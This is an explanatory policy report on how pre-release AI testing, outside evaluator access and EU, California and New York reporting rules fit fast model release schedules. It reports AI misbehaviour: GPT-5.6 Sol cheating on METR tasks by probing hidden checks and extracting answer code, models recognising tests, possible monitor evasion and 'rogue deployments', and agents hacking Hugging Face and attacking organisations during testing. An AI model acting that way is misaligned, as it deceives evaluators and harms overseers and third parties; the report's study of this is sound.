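# Getting AI risk information to governments before a model's release without long delays

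## Why testing and release schedules collide

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Some of the abilities that make these models useful also make them dangerous. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help both the people who repair it and the people who want to break into it. Developers therefore test a new model before releasing it to any customer. They sometimes invite outsiders to test it too, including two government bodies: Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

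Careful testing of one model can take weeks or months, and in 2026 the leading developers have released a new model every two or three months. A government that waits for thorough results may get them after customers already have the model and when its successor is nearly finished. If it requires the results before release, it delays every release. Whether a government can avoid both problems depends on when a company first has information about a model's risks and who else gets to see it.

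### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, saving copies called checkpoints along the way. Late checkpoints usually have most of the finished model's abilities. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. Safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and stay within its instructions, overlaps with reinforcement learning. The company's staff then start using the model for their work. Around the same time, evaluators run the pre-release tests, engineers add outer safeguards such as filters, and the company writes a system card, which reports test results and safeguards. The company often releases the model to chosen customers before a general release.

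Real projects are less orderly than that. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes only three stages (research, use by employees, and use by outsiders), with evaluation throughout and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

During training, only the developer knows anything about a model, but it can know a lot. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had judged on August 7 that its upcoming Astra models might have a "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety policy. GPT-6 Astra went to its first customers on September 3. A government told on August 7 would have had 27 days to act before that release, compared with 16 if it learned from the public post. Models can also pose risks before release. OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models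 internally grow with their capabilities, and it tightened its controls after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded from the incident that it should not rely on sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which it trains and tests models, as its only containment.

Internal use adds a different kind of evidence, because employees give the model real work and monitoring systems record what it does. OpenAI required an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend) before broader internal use of Astra. At this stage, only the developer has this information.

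Pre-release testing can let people outside the developer learn about a model, if the developer agrees. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. In a limited release, the chosen customers also begin to learn about the model. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) describes the distribution of Claude Mythos Preview from early April as strictly limited. The model went to companies that used it to look for vulnerabilities in critical software.

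Evidence about a model's risks accumulates fastest after general release, when anyone can contribute to it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents as sources for its risk assessments, along with model evaluations and expert advice. Post-release evidence is probably the best evidence about actual harm, but it comes too late for the decision to release that model and can only inform decisions about the next one.

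*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers do with test results: add technical mitigations, restrict access, delay deployment or investigate further. A government that has the results can ask for any of these, even where it has no power to order them. It can also warn the people who defend hospitals, banks and power networks, and get its own emergency teams ready. These actions have different deadlines. Defenders need weeks to find and patch weak points. A request for a fix is useful only while engineers can still change the model or its filters, and a request for delay must come before release day. Preparing emergency teams is still useful the evening before release.

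Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses. To judge the risk, an official also has to know who will have access to the model, how well its safeguards hold and how exposed the likely targets are.

### What makes risk information usable

Risk information is usable if it arrives before the decision it could affect, covers a version of the model close to the one released, comes with a stated level of confidence, and reaches someone who can act on it. This working definition is meant for comparing policies and has no legal standing.

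Whether risk information arrives in time depends on the decision it is meant to inform. A system card published on launch day is too late to inform the launch, but it may still be useful to a hospital deciding whether to adopt the model, or to a ministry thinking about the next release.

The condition about versions matters because a model keeps changing until release, and because one model can reach the public in several forms. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while Mythos goes only to vetted organisations (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Testing Mythos would reveal a good deal about what Fable could do if someone got around its safeguards, but very little about how hard it is to get around them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier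 AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that testers who see only the commercial product may miss the full extent of the model's capabilities, because the guardrails hide it. Ideally, testers would have access to both forms.

Confidence is where a short summary misleads most easily. "We found no dangerous capability" can mean that the model lacks the capability or that the testers failed to bring it out, which is a false negative. Ziosi and colleagues give several reasons why the second happens: testers may use less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have, and small changes in prompting can shift the results a lot. Access makes a difference as well. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

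- AL1: testers can only query the model and read its outputs, with minimal information about it.
- AL2: they get limited access to its internals and substantial information.
- AL3: they get full access, including the ability to retrain the model for a test, and comprehensive information.

They think AL1 might be enough for a minor update, and AL3 might suit a case where the deployment decision depends on the result. A finding of "nothing dangerous" is much weaker after four days at AL1 than after a month at AL3, and a government that receives only the finding cannot tell which kind of testing produced it.

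Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 produced more remarks than earlier models about possibly being in a test, and that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to verify (Mynavi News, *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ*, 2026). More testing time would not obviously solve this problem.

It is harder to notice when the last condition fails and results don't reach anyone able to act on them. Ziosi and colleagues found little consensus on how developers and testers should disclose outside test results or act on them. A testing institute may fully understand a result but have no authority over the release, and the official with that authority may never hear about it.

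Satisfying all four at once is hard. Testers who start early, on a checkpoint, get results in time, but the model will still change. If they wait for the final version, they have only days to test it, and any extra time they take to become more confident means the results arrive after the decision.

### The pace of releases in 2026

The dates below cover two developers' main releases. They omit smaller models and some intermediate ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so the real pace is somewhat faster.

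| Date in 2026 | Developer | Release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 5 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 |
| April 7 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (limited) |
| April 23 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 |
| June 9 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (general), Mythos 5 (limited) |
| September 1 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 (general), Mythos 5.1 (limited) |
| September 3 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (organisations first) |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 (general), Mythos 5.2 (limited) |
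| November 17 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

The gaps between Anthropic's releases are 63, 84 and 69 days. OpenAI took 49 days from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and 75 from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first judged no existing safeguards sufficient for a Mythos-class model, then released one to the public less than three months later.

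Some releases need fresh testing even though their version numbers barely change. Mynavi News reported that on an Anthropic test of how often a model finds known vulnerabilities in unpatched software, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% and Mythos 5.2, ten weeks later, scored 89.6%.

Outside testers usually work near the end of these gaps. Charnock and colleagues found that testers often get days instead of weeks. UK AISI and Apollo, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Longer windows let testers design new tests, repeat them and fix their mistakes, but also tie up the developer's staff and can interfere with the release schedule.

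Companies sometimes delay releases. OpenAI took additional time over GPT-6 Astra to meet its safety standards, according to NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT-6 Astra* (2026). It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. OpenAI says its new requirements slow releases. The pace is therefore partly a choice, which developers currently make.

### Delay and throughput

"Review takes too long" can mean that a given model waits too long (delay) or that reviewers get through too few models in a year (throughput). A policy can do well on one and badly on the other.

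Take an illustrative example with invented round numbers. Five developers each release a model every 60 days, which makes about 30 models a year. The average number of reviews running at once is the number of models per day multiplied by the length of a review in days:

- 5-day reviews: 30/365 × 5 ≈ 0.4 at once
- 30-day reviews: 30/365 × 30 ≈ 2.5 at once
- 90-day reviews: 30/365 × 90 ≈ 7.4 at once

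With 5-day reviews, a single team is idle more than half the time. With 90-day reviews, a government needs seven or eight full teams, each with the expertise and secure computers for the work. If it has them, it can still review all 30 models each year, but every model is released late.

With too few review teams, on the other hand, models queue for review. Suppose 30 models arrive a year, two teams review them, and each review takes 30 days, the length of the government preview in the US executive order of June 2026. The teams can finish only about 24 models a year, so if arrivals are evenly spaced, the last model of the first year waits about 80 days before its review starts. Under a legal limit of 30 days, the teams would then have to either miss the deadline or do only a nominal review.

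How much a wait affects a developer depends on the length of its release cycle. If a developer has a new model ready every 60 days and each review begins when the model is otherwise ready to ship, a 30-day review takes up half the cycle. With a 90-day review, the next model is ready while the previous one still has 30 days of review left.

How long a review delays a release depends partly on when the review starts. A 30-day review that begins 25 days before the planned release delays it by five days. Starting earlier is the easiest way to cut delay, but the tested version will then differ more from the released one. Starting earlier also doesn't let reviewers handle more models, because each review takes just as much work.

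### What people disagree about

Some people worry most that fast releases leave risks undetected. Charnock and colleagues argue that without access before release, outside testers cannot catch dangerous capabilities in time, and that companies then make worse decisions, which could cause harm. OpenAI now takes a similar position, at least publicly: "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress."

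Others stress the harms of delay. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* warned that business developers and consumers would face longer release cycles. Delay can also hurt defenders, because software flaws stay open while they wait for tools that could find them. GPT-6 Astra, for example, found two previously unknown vulnerabilities during its evaluations, NDTV Profit reported. This argument is weaker where a limited release can give defenders the model first, but only the chosen defenders benefit from that.

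A long delay can also make a developer lose ground to competitors. A 90-day hold on GPT-6 Astra from September 3 would have ended on December 2. By then Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten it on some coding benchmarks and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it on a widely used overall index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), and OpenAI's own successor would have been ready for two weeks. Much of that loss comes from waiting while rivals do not. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) recounts OpenAI's argument for shared rules, which is that a lab that holds back by itself can lose ground, whereas under common rules each lab would know what its rivals have to do. If every developer had to wait equally long, their order would stay roughly the same, but the rule would not help them against companies it didn't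 cover, and users and defenders would still be waiting.

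## What outside testers can learn in a week or a month

In a week, outside testers can run the tests they already have and find a model's more obvious flaws. In a month, they can also build tests for that particular model, repeat runs that went wrong, and try harder to bring out abilities the model does not show at first. Charnock and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that testers with one to three weeks rely on basic prompting, shared tools and public benchmarks, which give a rough idea of whether a model is near a dangerous threshold. These testers do not probe the model's abilities deeply, and they have little confidence in their results.

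The longer period in their comparison is 20 business days, or four weeks, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Testers can use the extra time to repeat tests, and doing four times as many runs halves the random error in an estimate. They can also run new tests, which can reveal things that repeating the old ones would not.

The model can also change within four weeks, so testers may report on a version that the developer never releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives some evidence that such changes matter. Anthropic tested several snapshots during training and found that some did better on weapons-related tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. It used the highest score from any snapshot. This is a cautious way to estimate capabilities, but it provides little information about safeguards, which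 engineers may still be changing in the last days before release.

Testers can also start early and then check that their results hold for the final model. Anthropic gave outsiders late snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, compared them with the final model, and found no significant differences in the behaviours under study. UK AISI likewise confirmed that its findings on an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 seemed representative of the final version. If a short comparison at the end is usually enough, testers can do most of their work while the developer is still finishing the model.

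### How long testers have had

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the access periods that developers and testers have made public. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so single entries may contain errors, though most come with a quotation from a system card or a tester's report. The testers below include METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks.

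| Model | Release | Outside tester | Documented time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | a week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | one week |
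| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testers also don't spend all of their access time testing. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Many developers don't publish how long testers had access, so the periods in the table may not be typical. Still, Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days of access.

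UK AISI got no time to test Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reported that another outside tester, METR, did test the 5.1 models, and that METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's own assessment of the models' ability to automate AI research.

Not every short testing window is due to a tight release date. SecureBio finished its work on GPT-5.5 on April 9, two weeks before the release, so OpenAI could perhaps have given SecureBio more time without moving the date.

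Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the new o3 model had days. People involved said that the work was less thorough and had too few resources, and that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests, which involve retraining a model on specialised data, only on older and weaker models.

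OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The company also responded to the complaint that testers saw unfinished checkpoints, saying these were nearly identical to the final models.

Both sides are partly right. Outside testers had about two and a half months with GPT-4o before its release in May 2024, by miclchen's estimate, which is far longer than any period in the table. But not every tester had only "days" with o3. METR put its work on o3 and a smaller related model at three weeks (OpenAI's system card lists 15 days), and it got another three weeks with GPT-5 that summer. Since then, the documented periods have mostly been between three working days and two weeks.

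### What access and information can replace

Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer that can't give testers more time can partly make up for it by giving them deeper access or more information.

Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only read outputs needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With access to log-probabilities, the numbers from which a model picks each next piece of text, a tester who knows which exact answer to look for can calculate how likely it is without waiting for it to appear.

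Testers can also save time if the developer tells them its own results, the known weaknesses of its filters and what data it left out of training, because they can then go straight to the doubtful areas. Sharing these documents delays the release very little, so a government can probably ask for them more easily than for another two weeks of testing.

Testers need time to read documents and use deeper access, so neither helps much in a three-day window. Some flaws, such as backdoors (hidden behaviours that only a certain trigger sets off), are also nearly impossible to detect from outputs alone, however long the tester tries. Charnock and colleagues see deeper access mainly as an addition to testing time. They attach at least 20 business days even to AL1, the shallowest of their three access levels, and more to AL3.

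Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 quotes METR's assessment of Mythos 5. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not get one because the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR then relied on the general trend in capabilities and a small amount of information from Anthropic, and judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects that take several weeks. It said a more confident answer would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

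### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) had much better access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails), and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up the model in Codex, its coding tool, and updated answers to a questionnaire about the model and its use inside the company. METR published its findings on June 26, 2026, but didn't say how many days it had for testing. OpenAI called the whole period before general release, which included a limited preview, its most extensive evaluation period yet.

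METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A horizon of ten hours doesn't mean that the model runs for ten hours. To measure the horizon, METR gives a model software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rate, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

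GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it smuggled code into its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of checks. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts:

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
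| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

If cheating counts as failure, the model seems to fail at many long tasks, and the curve crosses 50% early. If it counts as success, the curve stays high beyond the longest tasks in the set, so the crossing point is mostly extrapolation. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

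More time would have narrowed some of this. METR thinks that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat. With a few more weeks, it could have closed the loopholes, reworded the instructions and rerun the long tasks until it had enough attempts without cheating. That would have shrunk the 13-to-11,400-hour interval in particular. More time would not settle how to count a right result reached by forbidden means, because a successful exploit shows real ability to someone worried about misuse but is a failure to someone who wants to know whether the model can do a researcher's job. If the true figure is far above the range of METR's tasks, METR would also need new, longer tasks, which take so long to make that it would have to start before the model arrived.

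Although the measurement failed, METR reached a conclusion that an official could use. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, or that the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. The weakness is that METR depended on OpenAI for this information and needed its consent to publish anything that relied on it. OpenAI's legal and communications teams also reviewed the post. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but also that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

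### Models that recognise tests

More time helps testers little when a model recognises that it is being tested, as Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes seems to, because a longer test of the same kind only shows them more of how the model behaves in tests.

Test results are harder to interpret when a model detects that it is being tested, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI found that the model mentioned being in an evaluation in 16.6% of scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo found very little deception, but could not rule out that this was partly because the model had detected the test.

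Opus 4.6 mentioned testing far less, in 2.3% of UK AISI's interactions, but it was better at telling tests from real use. When UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. So when a model doesn't mention testing, that is weak evidence that it believes the situation is real.

UK AISI and Apollo both found that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested, but they responded differently. UK AISI had three working days to test whether the model would sabotage safety research. It found no instance, but said that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that test awareness complicated the result. Apollo received its first checkpoint on January 24, 12 days before the release. It saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model showed so much open awareness of testing that Apollo gave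 no formal assessment. The experiments needed to get around the problem would have taken too long. A government would have learned something from either response, but only if it also received the caveats.

Testers can deal with test recognition by making tests more realistic. Anthropic ran some of its behavioural tests of Mythos 5 in real company codebases, and the model seemed to have trouble distinguishing these tests from ordinary work. Testers can also suppress the model's internal patterns that go with suspecting a test and then repeat the test, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. Outside testers would need the full access of AL3 to do the same, and according to Charnock and colleagues, none had tried such methods on a closed commercial model as of January 2026.

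METR had a related worry about GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's faults were fairly overt, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported them. But if a later model shows fewer faults, it may have improved, or it may have learned to evade the monitors. METR thinks evaluators cannot tell which from pre-release testing, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems. This is one argument for placing evaluators inside companies.

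Some questions may be better studied on a regular schedule than before each release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a month in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them hard to shut down. A week with one finished model would probably not have been enough to answer that. This arrangement doesn't delay releases, but it doesn't guarantee information about any particular model either. Each company could also drop out without public notice before approving the use of its non-public information.

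### Prepared and automated tests

Heidecke's claim that automation saves time is right up to a point. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran about 2,400 automated investigations, in which one AI model simulates users and situations for another and then scores the transcript. No team of people could do that in a week. Prepared tests also save design time, because METR can give each new model the same software tasks. But METR has few staff, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements may appear some time after a release, or that METR may skip a release entirely.

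Prepared tests also go out of date. They save design time, but they show almost nothing once every new model passes them. Opus 4.6 scored nearly 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic said that its current cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress. Four months later, Mythos 5 beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but one of the AI research tasks that Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous ability.

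They can also carry old mistakes forward. One of those research tasks measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. While testing Mythos 5, Anthropic discovered that every earlier run, back to Claude Opus 4, had used whatever processor was available, so the scores depended partly on the hardware. When it repeated the test for its recent models with the processor held constant, the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose by 59% and that of Mythos Preview by 43%, while that of Opus 4.6 rose by only 2%. Finding an error like this requires someone with enough time to question the scores.

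Automation under time pressure creates another risk. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results. Anthropic thought the danger was small for this model, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own assessment this way and that hurried teams may accept code they don't fully understand. The blogger thezvi is more critical, and argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's formal tests have not kept up with capabilities and that the company now proceeds "on the basis of vibes".

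Tests with human participants are the hardest to speed up. In one trial of Mythos 5, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Independent experts graded the plans and estimated that they would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. The sessions were short, but the trial also required finding the participants, writing the scenario and grading the plans. For its human trials, Anthropic generally used an earlier snapshot of the model with its safeguards removed. It expected the snapshot's dangerous abilities to be broadly similar to the final model's, but did not compare the two directly.

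### When to stop testing

The choice between finding more flaws and releasing sooner can be put into a simple model. The numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new model has a serious flaw, which would cost society 1,000 units if it reached the public. Each day of delay costs 0.5 units. After t days of testing, testers miss the flaw with probability e^(−t/10). The expected cost is then:

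0.02 × 1,000 × e^(−t/10) + 0.5t

| Days of testing | Chance of missing the flaw | Expected loss from flaw | Cost of delay | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 7 | 50% | 9.9 | 3.5 | 13.4 |
| 14 | 25% | 4.9 | 7.0 | 11.9 |
| 28 | 6% | 1.2 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| 90 | 0.01% | 0.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |

After t days of testing, another day lowers the expected loss by about 2 × e^(−t/10) units. Testing should stop when this falls to 0.5, the loss from a day's delay. It does so when e^(−t/10) is 0.25, after 10 × ln 4, or about 14 days. The best policy in this model therefore leaves a 25% chance of missing the flaw.

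If testing becomes twice as fast, so that the chance of a miss is e^(−t/5), the best stopping point is about 10 days, with a 12.5% chance of a miss. The total loss falls from 11.9 to 7.7. The gain from faster testing is therefore best split between releasing sooner and lowering the chance of a miss. An early start helps even more. If testers work at the original speed but begin 14 days before the model is otherwise ready, those days cause no delay, and the total loss falls to 4.9, assuming the model doesn't change in the meantime.

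The best testing period depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. If the flaw would cause a loss of 10,000 units, the best period is 37 days. If each day of delay causes a loss of 5 units instead of 0.5, it's best not to test at all.

The formula also assumes that testers would eventually find any flaw. If 30% of serious flaws are undetectable with the access testers have, perhaps because the AI model recognises tests, the best stopping point moves earlier, to about 10 days, even though the chance of missing a serious flaw is then 55%. In that case, different access or stronger safeguards would help more than extra days of testing. The formula may also overstate how much testers find in the first few days, since they have to set up their tools first, which would make very short testing windows worse than they look here.

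The model also leaves out false alarms, rival developers, the possibility of releasing to a small group first, and fixes after release. It treats finding a flaw as the same as fixing it, but engineers need time to make a repair, and someone must be willing to wait for it. Nothing in it separates the developer's losses from other people's, though a developer bears much of the loss from delay and most of the harm from a flaw may fall on others. If the developer expected to bear only a tenth of that harm and all of the loss from delay, its own best choice in this model would be no testing at all.

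## Reports due at launch in the EU, California and New York

Developers may test too little if left to themselves. The EU, California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report on a new model's most serious risks by release day, but none of these laws requires them to wait for a government to read the report before releasing the model.

### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced ones. Most leading developers comply by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), although Meta refused to sign it that year. Its safety chapter commits signatories to sending a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

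A Model Report resembles a system card, but it goes to a regulator and has to contain more:

- a description of the model, its training, its uses inside the company and each version that will go on sale
- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, its safety margin, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- all relevant test results, the methods behind them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test
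- the safeguards and security measures, with the safeguards' known limitations
- the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators had, and any available reports by the outsiders
- plans for developing the model over the next six months, and how future models may differ
- anything that changes the wider risk picture, such as a new training method or reasoning that people find harder to read

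The random samples help officials catch false negatives. Suppose a company reports that its model failed a hacking test when the testing software had crashed. An official who reads the transcripts might notice, and the AI Office can ask for more samples.

The report is due by the time the company places the model on the EU market. The company may redact only what national security laws require. It can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company immediately sends an interim report. The interim report must give the company's reasons for going ahead and any changes in the wider risks. On release day, the AI Office may therefore have the company's reasons but not the full test results.

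A company has to update its report when something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as a major incident or evidence that a test was flawed. If the company wants to change the model in a way that undermines the case, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before customers get the change. But it then has five business days to give the AI Office the update, so officials may see it after customers have the new version. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, though this rule may rarely matter for a company that releases a better model every two or three months.

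The Code also requires tests by independent outsiders, unless the company searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model is similar enough to one already assessed. Evaluation teams, including outside ones, should have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days, but only as an example. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code also calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

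Companies have lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have gone through a full assessment, with its report already at the AI Office. The company compares the two models separately for each type of risk, and the new one has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
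- The new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards would materially raise the risk.

The company can then skip the outside tests for that risk. If the new model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. It must still give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison.

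This saves work on small updates, but few frontier releases would qualify for every risk. For instance, Mythos 5.2 was clearly better than Mythos 5.1 at finding software vulnerabilities, so Anthropic would struggle to call it similarly safe with respect to cyberattacks. It might still qualify for another risk, such as large-scale manipulation.

### The deadlines for an invented model

Suppose a company releases its first model of this kind on a Monday, day 0, and there are no public holidays. Under the AI Act, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets, or will meet, the computing threshold for systemic risk (10^25 operations in training). Under the Code, it also needs a Framework, a document that sets out how it manages these risks across its models.

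| Day | Event or deadline |
| --- | --- |
| −98 | Training passes the computing threshold |
| −84 | Last day to notify the Commission |
| −56 | Last day to approve the Framework, four weeks after notification |
| −49 | Last day to give the AI Office the Framework |
| −35 to −10 | Outside evaluators test the model for 20 business days |
| 0 | Release; Model Report or interim report due |
| 21 | Full Model Report due, if the AI Office accepted a delay |
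| 42 | The company learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 47 | First incident report due |
| 70 | The company confirms an updated Model Report and releases a much more capable version |
| 75 | Second incident report due, if the company has not resolved the incident |
| 77 | Last day to give the AI Office the updated Model Report |
| 182 | Six-monthly update due, if no exemption applies |

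The deadline for the first incident report depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

Between day −49 and day 0, the AI Office knows that the model exists and how the company generally handles risk, but the Code does not require the company to tell it anything about this model's test results.

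Governments may get better warning of later models. In its Framework, the company has to estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built so far, and each Model Report covers its plans for the next six months. If the company releases a model every two or three months, that covers its next two or three models. These forecasts may be the most useful part of the Code for a government that wants to act early, but they are only high-level, and the Code allows for changes in plans.

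### The AI Office's powers and their first use

The rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office can now request technical documentation, evaluate models itself, demand corrective steps and issue fines. The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

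Another regulation, on how the Commission evaluates models, took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and hosting systems. This access can match that of the company's own employees. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging of its evaluators' activity.

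So far, the AI Office has mostly requested information from companies. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but Borak (2026) had already covered the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.) Some of the requests concerned safety and security. Nemko Digital reports that these covered the access companies gave outside evaluators and what the companies did with the evaluators' recommendations.

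The clearest evidence of poor compliance concerns copyright and transparency. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received requests because they had not published the required summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer, in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations during testing. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January.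 A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

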